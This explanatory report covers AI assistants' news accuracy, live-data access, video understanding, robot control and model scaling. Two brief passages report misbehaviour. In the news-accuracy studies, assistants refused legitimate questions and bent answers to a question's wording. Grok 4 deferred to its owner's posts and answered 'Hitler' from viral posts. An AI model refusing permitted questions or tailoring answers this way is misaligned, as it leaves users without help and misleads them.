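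They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. The categories overlap because one answer can have several problems.

Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) put down largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three must have averaged

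(4 × 45% − 76%) ÷ 3 ≈ 35%.

So the headline figure of 45% doesn't describe any of the four very well. It also isn't a rate of false answers, because an answer that gave the right facts but credited them to the wrong newspaper could count towards it.

A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC sorts the failures into types, including invented links, false statements about whether a source is available, and stories credited to an outlet that had only republished them. Assistants also refused legitimate questions, sounded overconfident, or changed their answers to suit the wording of a question. Better access to fresh data would do little to fix most of these failures, because they concern how the assistant uses its sources.

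The graders knew their subject but had a stake in the results, because they worked for news organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience. The EBU has since used the results to argue for regulation. The study also tested the versions of the assistants available in 2025. The EBU and BBC reported improvements since an earlier BBC study, though they cautioned that results from many broadcasters aren't directly comparable with those from one. Error rates in late 2026 may be much lower.

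The EBU planned to repeat the research, but in July 2026 it still relied on the old figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, the Reuters Institute's annual survey had found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

A British test from 2026 is more recent but narrower. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for timeliness, factuality, transparency, consistency and civic responsibility.

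Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current. Several also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The outdated answers matter most when they concern someone's rights or benefits, because a person who acts on last year's rule may lose money.

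Full Fact repeated its questions daily, so its test could show whether a chatbot gave the same answer from one day to the next, which a single round can't. In a handful of cases it clearly didn't. Possible reasons include chance in how models choose their words, different search results and an update by the developer. A user who asks once can't tell whether the chatbot would have answered better on another day. With only 22 questions, the test is better at revealing kinds of error than at measuring how common they are, and most of its topics change over months rather than minutes.

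### Is exclusive live data a lasting advantage?

Access to X helps a model most in the first minutes after something happens. Witnesses may post about an earthquake or a shooting before any news site has an article, and a model that can search only news sites will find nothing. SpaceX owns both X and xAI, so it can give Grok better access to X than competing models get, an advantage rivals can't reproduce by buying more chips.

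At present, however, the access isn't exclusive. X lets all outside developers search posts from the last seven days, and paying customers can search the archive back to 2006. Pydantic, a software company that makes tools for AI agents, explains that X search is built in only for xAI's models, but a program that uses another model can run the search through Grok and use the results. Pydantic's sample code does this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. SpaceX's real advantage is its control over the terms. It could raise the price or end the access, but it would have to give up some income from developers.

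Google's results in the EBU study are a reason to doubt that owning the data is enough. Google runs the world's most widely used search engine, so it probably has one of the best indexes of the news. But Gemini had significant problems more than twice as often as any other assistant tested, mainly because of its sourcing. That was a fault in one product in 2025, and Google may have fixed it since.

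Posts on X are also harder to use well than news articles, partly because nobody checks them before they appear. Sorting by "Latest" favours whoever posts first and sorting by "Top" favours popular posts, and neither selects for accuracy. X is valuable for its speed, but early in a breaking story there is little else to check a post against.

In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched, found viral posts about an earlier incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and answered "Hitler". *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted at the model's launch that it also gave weight to posts by X users, including Musk. xAI responded by rewriting the model's instructions, which Willison quotes. It told Grok to form its views by independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told the model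 that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" for questions about Grok itself, and to avoid searching either for such questions.

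## How do models take in video, and can they follow it live?

Before a language model can answer a question about a video, software picks out still frames and an encoder turns each one into tokens. The model then processes the tokens together with the question, so a recorded video is much like a long document. Live video is harder because the model has to answer before the rest of the video arrives, and for some uses it also has to decide when to respond.

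### From frames to tokens

Most video has 24 to 60 frames a second, more than a model can process at a reasonable cost. By default, Gemini receives one frame a second, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*.

Each frame goes to the vision encoder, which cuts it into square patches. Patches are often about 16 pixels wide, so a frame of 1,280 × 720 pixels would have 80 × 45, or 3,600. The encoder turns the colour values of each patch into a list of numbers, then compares the patches with each other so that the list for a blue patch can reflect whether it belongs to the sky or a shirt. Processing thousands of tokens per frame would take a lot of computation, so systems usually shrink the frame or merge neighbouring patches. Gemini uses 66 tokens for a frame at low resolution and 258 at high resolution.

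Sound has its own encoder. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the one in an Alibaba model that takes in text, pictures, sound and video. The software measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then compresses these measurements sixteenfold, to 6.25 tokens a second, so each token covers 160 milliseconds.

The system then arranges all the tokens in order of time. Qwen3.5-Omni alternates between picture and sound tokens and writes the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each piece of video. Alibaba's previous model represented time only through the numbers that mark each token's position. In long videos those numbers were too far apart, which made it harder to relate distant moments. With written timestamps, Qwen3.5-Omni can connect a question about "the goal at 12:40" to the right frames.

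### Attached encoders and joint training

Developers can add vision to a finished text model. They take an encoder already trained on pictures and captions, connect it to the text model with a small extra network, and train the combination on pictures and videos paired with text. Or they can train the language model on all the media together from an early stage. Both approaches use encoders, so finding an encoder in a model doesn't show which approach the developer used.

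Qwen3.5-Omni is an example of joint training. Alibaba mixed text, pictures, sound and video from early in the main training stage, and used more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. It still trained the audio encoder separately, on 40 million hours of speech that another Qwen model had transcribed. Joint training can make a model worse at text, but Alibaba reports that Qwen3.5-Omni is no worse at text than Qwen models of the same size that don't handle sound.

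Kimi K2.5 falls somewhere in between. Moonshot AI started from the finished text model K2, added a vision encoder, and continued training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material. The encoder has about 400 million parameters and the whole model has 1 trillion, so the encoder's share is

400 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.04%.

Adding vision therefore hardly changes a model's parameter count, and a high count is no evidence that a model can take in video. How the model uses the visual tokens depends on the other 99.96% of the weights and on the training data.

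### How much video fits into a model's input

The number of tokens per second of video determines how much video a model can process at once. The next table gives the limits for a Gemini model that accepts a million tokens. Google used to quote 258 tokens per frame as the standard rate, but low resolution is now the default.

| Setting | Picture tokens per second | Sound tokens per second | Sum | Video in a million tokens |
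|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, 1 frame a second | 66 | 32 | 98 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| High resolution, 1 frame a second | 258 | 32 | 290 | 57 minutes |
| Low resolution, 10 frames a second | 660 | 32 | 692 | 24 minutes |

Timestamps and other added information raise the first two sums to about 100 and 300 tokens, which shortens the times slightly. The user's question and the model's answer also have to fit.

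Qwen3.5-Omni accepts 256,000 tokens, which Alibaba equates to 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second. That is about 640 tokens a second, more than twice Gemini's higher rate. Pictures use far more tokens than sound, which takes only 6.25 a second. Ten hours of sound therefore fit in the same input, using 225,000 tokens.

Google's newer Flash models can skip most of a long video. In what Google calls agentic mode, the model first looks at the transcript or a few frames, then requests the passages it needs at a suitable frame rate and resolution. Google says this saves up to 88% of the tokens and improves quality by about 7%. But PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* points out that these figures come from different tests. The test with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy, so a developer shouldn't expect both.

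### What one frame a second misses

Software that samples one frame a second discards 29 of every 30 frames in an ordinary video. This loses little in a lecture or a conversation, because the picture changes slowly and the sound encoder processes all of the audio. Google warns that the model may miss details during fast motion or quick scene changes.

At one frame per second, an event shorter than a second may fall between two frames. Its chance of appearing in one equals its length in seconds, so the model would see a 0.15-second blink about 15% of the time. A tennis serve at 200 kilometres an hour crosses the court in less than half a second. The model might get one frame with the ball in the server's hand and the next with the opponent already swinging, and would have to guess whether the serve was in.

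Repeated movements cause a different problem. If someone skips rope at exactly two jumps a second, frames sampled once a second all show the same position, so the person seems to hang in the air or stand still. In general, one frame a second is too slow to count anything that repeats more often than once every two seconds. If the video has sound, the model may still be able to count the landings from the audio.

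Developers can set a higher frame rate for a short clip, though this uses more tokens, as shown above. That works when they know in advance which clip matters. With a live camera, the software has to set the rate before anyone knows whether something fast is about to happen.

### What changes when the video is live

*SimplePro* (2026), a paper on live video, distinguishes three settings. In the offline setting, the model has the whole video before it answers. In reactive streaming, frames keep arriving and the model answers a question using only those received so far. In proactive streaming, the user gives an instruction such as "tell me when the water boils", and the model has to decide when to respond.

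In reactive streaming, a question asked ten minutes into a live video is in effect a question about a ten-minute recording. A model that handles recordings well can therefore do much of this work if it is fast enough.

A proactive streaming system must decide at every step whether to speak or stay silent. VideoLLM-online, an early research system from 2024, makes this prediction after each frame. *OmniPro* (2026) explains that other systems leave the choice to a small separate classifier, so the large model runs only when there is something to report. *IPIBench* (2026) describes further variants, including LION-FS, which makes quick timing decisions and reasons about the content more slowly, and MMDuet2, which uses reinforcement learning with "no reply" as one of the permitted actions.

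Decisions about whether to speak have to be very accurate. A model that checks the video once a second makes 3,600 of them an hour. If it wrongly speaks in 1% of them, it will interrupt the user 36 times an hour. Raising the threshold for speaking reduces interruptions but makes the model report real events late or miss them.

A live video can also run longer than any fixed input limit. At 300 tokens a second, video fills a million-token input in 56 minutes, and replies would be slow well before then if the model had to read the whole history for each one. So the system has to drop old frames. A common method is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent stretch of video, along with notes or compressed records of what came before. The system has to make these records before the user asks a question, so if the user asks where they left their keys 20 minutes ago, the answer depends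 on whether the records happen to include the keys.

In *BLIP-Live*, Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making ordinary offline models work proactively. Combining a sliding window, a memory of the conversation so far and a fixed response format consistently gave the best results. They also trained models on human annotations showing what to say and when. One of these, based on Qwen, beat several closed models on proactive tests and improved on its baselines by up to 44%. Much of the ability to follow live video therefore comes from timing and memory, which a developer can improve without making the model larger.

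### How quickly can a model reply?

The Qwen Omni models can start speaking within a second because their two main parts, the Thinker and the Talker, work at the same time. The Thinker reads the incoming tokens and writes the answer as text, and the Talker turns the answer into speech while the Thinker is still writing. In Qwen3.5-Omni, both parts are mixture-of-experts models, and together with the encoders they have "hundreds of billions" of parameters.

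The system saves time by processing video and sound in chunks as they arrive. By the time the user finishes a question, the Thinker has already read most of the input. The Talker then produces its first piece of sound without waiting for a full sentence. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that in the previous version, the Talker no longer depended on the Thinker's internal representation of the text. This lets a developer insert a search tool or a safety filter that changes the text before the Talker speaks it.

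Alibaba calculated how long each version of Qwen3.5-Omni takes to produce its first sound, in milliseconds:

| Conversations at once | Flash, sound only | Flash, with video | Plus, sound only | Plus, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 | 426 | 435 | 651 |
| 4 | 298 | 891 | 619 | 1,515 |
| 8 | 352 | 1,625 | 955 | 1,980 |

Plus, the larger model, replies more slowly than Flash, but Alibaba ran the two on different amounts of hardware, so size isn't the only difference. When Flash handles eight conversations at once instead of one, it takes nearly four times as long to reply to video but only 1.5 times as long to reply to sound. Processing many conversations together therefore makes a service cheaper to run but lengthens its pauses. People in conversation typically leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds between turns.

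Delays in practice are longer than these theoretical figures. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured an average delay of 702 milliseconds for the older Qwen3-Omni on Alibaba's cloud service, using sound without video, compared with Alibaba's theoretical figure of 234 milliseconds. Network delay probably explains part of the gap. Alibaba had released the model's weights, but the fast speech component was available only on its cloud service. Engineers who ran the model themselves could get text quickly, but speech was far too slow for a conversation.

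The frame rate adds to the delay. At one frame a second, an event may not reach the model until a second after it happens. If Plus then takes 651 milliseconds to start speaking, the user hears the first sound up to 1.65 seconds after the event. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 23 metres in that time, so such a system is too slow to warn someone about traffic, though it can help them follow a recipe.

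### Did other AI systems understand live video before Grok 5?

When Musk said in November 2025 that no other AI could understand video in real time, as he promised Grok 5 would, several systems already accepted live video:

| Date | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | VideoLLM-online | Research system that comments on a video as it plays |
| December 11, 2024 | Google's Live API with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Lets developers send live video and sound to Gemini |
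| December 12, 2024 | ChatGPT's voice mode with video | Answers questions about a phone's camera picture or screen |
| March 2025 | Gemini Live with camera | Offers the same in Google's app, at first to paying users |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Omni | Open-weight model that takes in video and replies in speech |
| November 14, 2025 | Musk's statement about Grok 5 | Unreleased in December 2026 |

If Musk meant that no other AI could answer questions about a live camera picture, he was wrong, because ChatGPT had been able to do so for at least eleven months. Subscribers with access to the feature could point a phone at a bicycle and ask how to lower the seat.

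He may have meant a stricter standard, such as following fast action continuously and speaking up unprompted. The ChatGPT and Gemini camera modes mostly wait for the user to say something, and a year later researchers still considered proactive video an unsolved problem. His description of the competition was more reasonable by that standard.

### Scores on recorded video

Models have become good at answering questions about long recordings. The 1H-VideoQA test asks multiple-choice questions about videos roughly an hour long, with five options each, so guessing would give 20%. PPC Land reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash answers about 90% correctly in agentic mode, at close to $0.10 per question.

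On HourVideo, a similar test from 2024, human experts scored 85.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the best models for long video at the time, scored 37.3%. The two tests ask different questions, so the 90% score doesn't show that Gemini now understands long videos better than people do, but it probably means the gap is much smaller than it was in 2024.

Larger models in the same family do better on recorded video. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL in early 2025 in versions with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. On Video-MME, which has clips from 11 seconds to an hour long, they scored 61.5%, 65.1% and 73.3% without subtitles. The largest model, 24 times the size of the smallest, scored about 12 percentage points higher. The newer Gemini result suggests that the choice of frames can matter too, since agentic mode changes the model's input but not its weights.

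### Scores on streaming video

OVO-Bench is a widely used test of streaming video. Some questions concern what is happening at the moment, some concern earlier events, and others can be answered only after more of the video has arrived. *Response-G1* (2026) lists these scores, in per cent, for people and two open models:

| Questions about | People | TimeChat-Online (7 billion parameters) | VideoLLM-online (8 billion) |
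|---|---|---|---|
| The present moment | 93.2 | 58.6 | 20.8 |
| Earlier events | 92.3 | 42.0 | 17.7 |
| Events still to come | 92.9 | 36.4 | – |
| All three | 92.8 | 45.6 | – |

People do equally well on all three kinds of question, while TimeChat-Online scores lower on those that depend more on memory and timing. Its lowest score, 9.1%, was on questions about things the video doesn't show, where the right response is to say so. People scored 91.4% on those.

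Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the table gives little evidence of how far frontier models are behind people. It does show that size alone doesn't determine the result, since TimeChat-Online is slightly smaller than VideoLLM-online but scored nearly three times as high on questions about the present moment. A larger model that takes longer to reply, as Qwen3.5-Omni Plus does, could also understand a live video better and still be less useful for following it.

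OVO-Bench scores for events still to come also need some caution, because they can come from two methods whose results aren't comparable. According to *Em-Garde* (2026), few proactive models existed when OVO-Bench was designed, so its official method measures proactive ability indirectly, using offline accuracy. *Em-Garde* instead let each model choose when to respond, then measured how many of the right moments it caught and how many of its responses came at the right time.

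*SVUBench* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is a stricter test. It has 12,131 questions and 62,881 points at which the model should answer as the video plays, an average of about five per question. In one mode, the user gives the task partway through the video, and the model must list the relevant events it has already seen, with their times, before it continues. This tests whether it has kept the right information. The longest videos run for more than 30 minutes.

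For each event, there is a window in which an answer counts. A correct answer at the first opportunity scores 1, and a later one scores

10^(−delay ÷ τ),

where the delay runs from the start of the window. τ is usually the length of the event, but can't be shorter than the gap between sampled frames or longer than the window. For an event that lasts four seconds, a correct answer after two seconds scores 0.32 and one after four seconds scores 0.10.

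The test also penalises models that talk too much. If a model responds at most once to each event, its total score is

100 × 2U ÷ (N + M),

where U is the sum of its scores for the events, N the number of events and M the number of responses. A model that reports ten events correctly and at once gets 100. If it also makes 20 unnecessary remarks, it gets 2 × 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 50. If it makes no unnecessary remarks but is two seconds late each time, it gets 32. A low score can therefore come from a model that understands the video but has poor timing.

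However, Liang and colleagues record the time of a response as that of the last frame the model had seen when it began to write, so the time it takes to write the answer doesn't count. A model could do well on this test and still be too slow for a live conversation, so a developer would need to measure the delay separately.

### Language models that control robots

Controlling a robot is a harder test of live vision, because a late or mistaken action can change what happens next. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

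The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then did the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A full success scored 100 points, and partial progress earned some of them.

| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
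|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra never failed on the piano, the abacus or the conveyor. Handling loose objects was much harder. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

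These results show that language models can often work out the right movements from camera images and carry them out, but not that they can react in time, because a simulator can pause while the model computes its response. Anthropic paused the simulator between calls to the model in its own robot tests earlier in 2026. The Artificial Analysis scores would be evidence of live control only if the simulator kept running while the models computed their responses.

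How a model is connected to the robot also affects the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Such a controller can react many times a second while the language model decides more slowly what to do.

Tests on physical robots show how slow those decisions can be. According to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without any training for the robot. But each step of its reasoning took 18.56 seconds, and putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55. The article compares this with a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, which is not quite enough time for Astra to finish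 two steps of reasoning. At that speed, Astra did better as a supervisor. When it checked the movements that a specialised robot model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83%.

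## Are larger models more capable?

When a developer trains two models in the same way, the larger one usually scores higher. The difference is large on questions about obscure facts and often small on maths and coding problems. Size is a much weaker guide when the models come from different developers, and a new model can often match an older one several times its size.

### Two sizes of the same model

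DeepSeek V4-Flash and V4-Pro make a good comparison because DeepSeek trained them with largely the same data and methods. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters and 3.8 times as many active ones, and its training took 3.9 times as much compute. Straight after the main training, V4-Pro led by 25 points or more on the two tests of factual recall described earlier. It led by 7.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and by 7.1 points on the MATH problems. V4-Flash was slightly ahead on MGSM and CMath, two sets of easier maths problems.

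Some gaps are small because the test is too easy to separate the models. Both scored above 90% on GSM8K, another set of school maths problems. The same can happen on tests of factual knowledge. V4-Pro led by only 2.8 points on TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts.

*DeepSeek-V4* also gives scores for the finished models, with reasoning switched off and at maximum effort. All are in per cent:

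| Test | V4-Flash, off | V4-Flash, maximum | V4-Pro, off | V4-Pro, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 23.1 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 90.1 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition maths) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 55.2 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
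| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (long command-line tasks) | 49.1 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 67.9 |

On GPQA Diamond, reasoning adds 17 points to the scores of both V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, while the larger size adds only 2. On SimpleQA Verified, size adds at least 22 points and reasoning at most 13. V4-Flash with maximum reasoning scores higher than V4-Pro with none on four of the six tests. Comparing two models therefore reveals little about the effect of size if one of them reasoned for longer.

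Size also helps on Terminal-Bench, where V4-Pro leads by 10 or 11 points. One possible reason is that small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of tasks, and one that gets each step right 98.5% of the time will finish 47%.

Larger models store more facts, and reasoning helps them recall what they have stored, though it can't add facts they never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts in the test, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. With reasoning, they failed on only 11 to 12%.

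Other families show a similar, though not perfectly regular, pattern. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds that knowledge scores rise more consistently with parameter count than reasoning scores do. Reasoning still tends to improve, and *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) reports higher average scores on maths, science and code for the larger model in both families it tested.

How much larger models improve can also depend on the format of the answer. *CroissantMiner* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on reading papers and filling in a standard description of the datasets in them. The overall score rose from 0.376 at 4 billion parameters to 0.528 at 32 billion. Almost all of the gain came from fields that needed a long written answer, where the score rose from 0.272 to 0.484. In fields with more constrained answers, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter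 one.

### Models from different developers

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared open-weight models on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of direct comparisons. The next table lists the ratings alongside the models' published sizes, with V4-Flash's rating taken from DeepSeek's report.

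| Model | Total parameters | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1554 |
| GLM-5.1 | about 750 billion | 1535 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | about 230 billion | 1514 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 1484 |
| GLM-5 | about 750 billion | 1402 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1395 |

The largest of the six models has the highest rating, but the smallest ranks third. MiniMax-M2.7 outscored Kimi K2.6, a model more than four times its size, and would win 44% of comparisons with V4-Pro, which is seven times its size. The rank correlation between size and rating is about 0.5, but with only six models this could easily be chance.

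GLM-5.1 is the same size as GLM-5 but scored 133 points higher, a bigger gap than the one between MiniMax-M2.7 and V4-Pro. Further training can produce gains like this, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that scores on coding tasks kept rising as DeepSeek used more compute for reinforcement learning, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

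Size predicts factual recall better, even across developers. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), size explains 79% of the variation in recall among 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta's Llama models recalled more than expected for their size, and the Gemma and Qwen models recalled less, probably because of differences in training or data. Recall can be far from what size predicts. In DeepSeek's tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 36.9% on SimpleQA Verified, less than 3 points above V4-Flash, although Kimi K2.6 has 3.5 times as many parameters.

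The model that knows the most doesn't always do the best work. Of the six models that DeepSeek compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge (75.6%), and the lowest rating on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks (1314). Google hasn't published the model's size, but even a very large model could be poor at office tasks if its developer hadn't trained it much for them.

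### The densing law

Newer models tend to do better than older ones of the same size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and, with the help of some larger open models, fitted curves that relate size to benchmark scores. For any other model, the curves give an "effective" size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Capability density is then

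effective size ÷ actual size.

A 7-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density so far followed

ln(density) = A × t + B,

where t is the time in days and A is about 0.007. The density therefore doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. The tests covered general knowledge, logic, maths and programming. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes an updated version from November 2025, with 51 models and a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows nearly elevenfold in a year, and a model with 37 billion parameters could match a year-old one with 400 billion.

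DeepSeek's own models happen to fit this rate quite well. V4.1-Flash came out about five months after V4-Pro, so the law predicts that it could match V4-Pro with

1.6 trillion ÷ 2^(5 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 600 billion parameters.

The model has 552 billion parameters, not counting its lookup memory. Before further training, it scored slightly higher than V4-Pro on the MMLU-Pro exam questions (74.1% against 73.5%) and on HumanEval (79.4% against 76.8%). It scored lower on MATH (61.1% against 64.5%) and 13 points lower on obscure facts.

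Extra computation can't explain that result, because V4.1-Flash's main training took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than half of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek changed both the design and the data. It removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker models, added newer code, and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. We can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed, and one pair of models isn't enough to confirm a law.

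The exact rate is also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues calculate effective size by assuming that the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion will therefore look denser even if its design is no better, and developers have been training small models on more and more data to reduce serving costs. The largest reference model had fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective size of a large model is an extrapolation. The training data for newer models may also include more of the test questions. Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

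### Do newer models know more obscure facts?

If the densing law applied to obscure facts, recall at a fixed size should rise quickly. Li tested this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, fitting

score = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × months,

where c is the monthly gain for models of the same size. A tenfold increase in size was worth 14.9 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, time alone should therefore have added 14.9 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points a month, or about 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

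Li said this falsified the densing law. The two researchers who had found the scoring error in Li's first version reran this analysis too. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and scored the answers with and without the floor. Recall at a given size still hardly changed over time. But they argued that Li had refuted the law only for obscure facts, which it was never meant to cover. Over the same period, models of a given size had become much better at tests such as MMLU and HumanEval.

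The disagreement is mostly about the word "falsification". Li also accepts that models have become better at reasoning for their size, as their gains on GPQA Diamond showed. Li's explanation is that a better method can solve many problems, whereas a model has to store each obscure fact separately.

The researchers' defence of the law is incomplete, however. One of the five tests behind the law is MMLU, which Xiao and colleagues chose as a test of knowledge, yet Li found gains over time there too. Exam knowledge appears in thousands of textbooks and web pages, so developers can improve it by choosing better data, and many of the questions also need some reasoning. Whether models' factual knowledge improves therefore depends partly on how common the facts are.

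Li's result is also consistent with slow progress. The top of the confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, which is as much as a model would gain by growing 1.8-fold. That is far below the elevenfold growth the densing law implies.

### How fast does the required computation fall?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in training compute instead of parameters. This avoids one problem with the densing law, because training compute includes the extra computation used to train a small model on more data. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main training stage had fallen about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

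A later analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found a much faster rate. For each score on Artificial Analysis' index, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to produce a model with that score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the data support "much faster than threefold" better than any exact number.

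Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the benchmarks, with less than half as many parameters and about a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons before it answers and writes many more tokens, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

One critic objected that the high average came from a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the first model to reach a given score used far more compute than it needed, almost any successor will look much more efficient. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that these two models explained the result, but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models reason for longer and developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. The critic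 and the analyst agreed that threefold was too low.

These figures describe how quickly others can catch up with a result someone has already achieved. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can use the strongest existing model to write training data for a smaller one. A 16-fold yearly drop in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't mean that the best models improve as if their developers had 16 times as much.

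### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

People who think that larger models have stopped paying off usually cite two examples from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February of that year and described it as its largest model so far, without giving a parameter count. Sam Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks, because it didn't reason before answering. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent:

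| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, so it is hardly evidence against larger models being more capable. It disappointed people because o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, was far ahead in maths and coding. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had improved those skills more cheaply than increasing model size had. But o3-mini was very weak on factual questions, much as V4-Flash is compared with V4-Pro.

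OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times as much as for GPT-4o. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July. It recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which it said performed as well or better in many key areas at a much lower cost. GPT-4.5 was poor value for money for most developers, but a customer who mainly needed factual recall might have found it worth the price.

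When Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, it said the model had nearly 2 trillion total parameters, with 288 billion active. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta said it already beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests. Meta reported a score of 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. That is a small gain for about 17 times as much computation per token, but Meta had used Behemoth to help train Maverick, so part of Maverick's score was due to the larger model.

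In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released the weights, so outsiders couldn't test it. A developer can therefore spend a great deal on a very large model and still not get one worth releasing. We can't tell from this case whether the cause was the size, the data or mistakes in training.

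### The larger models of 2026

Several of the strongest models of 2026 are reportedly larger than their predecessors. In Li's test, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% without reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li takes this as a sign that GPT-5.5 is larger. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, scored only 0.9 points higher, which would make sense if OpenAI had given it more time to reason rather than more parameters.

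GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos models are also rumoured to be much larger than most earlier models. Even if they are, nobody outside the companies can say how much of their improvement came from the extra parameters rather than from more data or more reinforcement learning.

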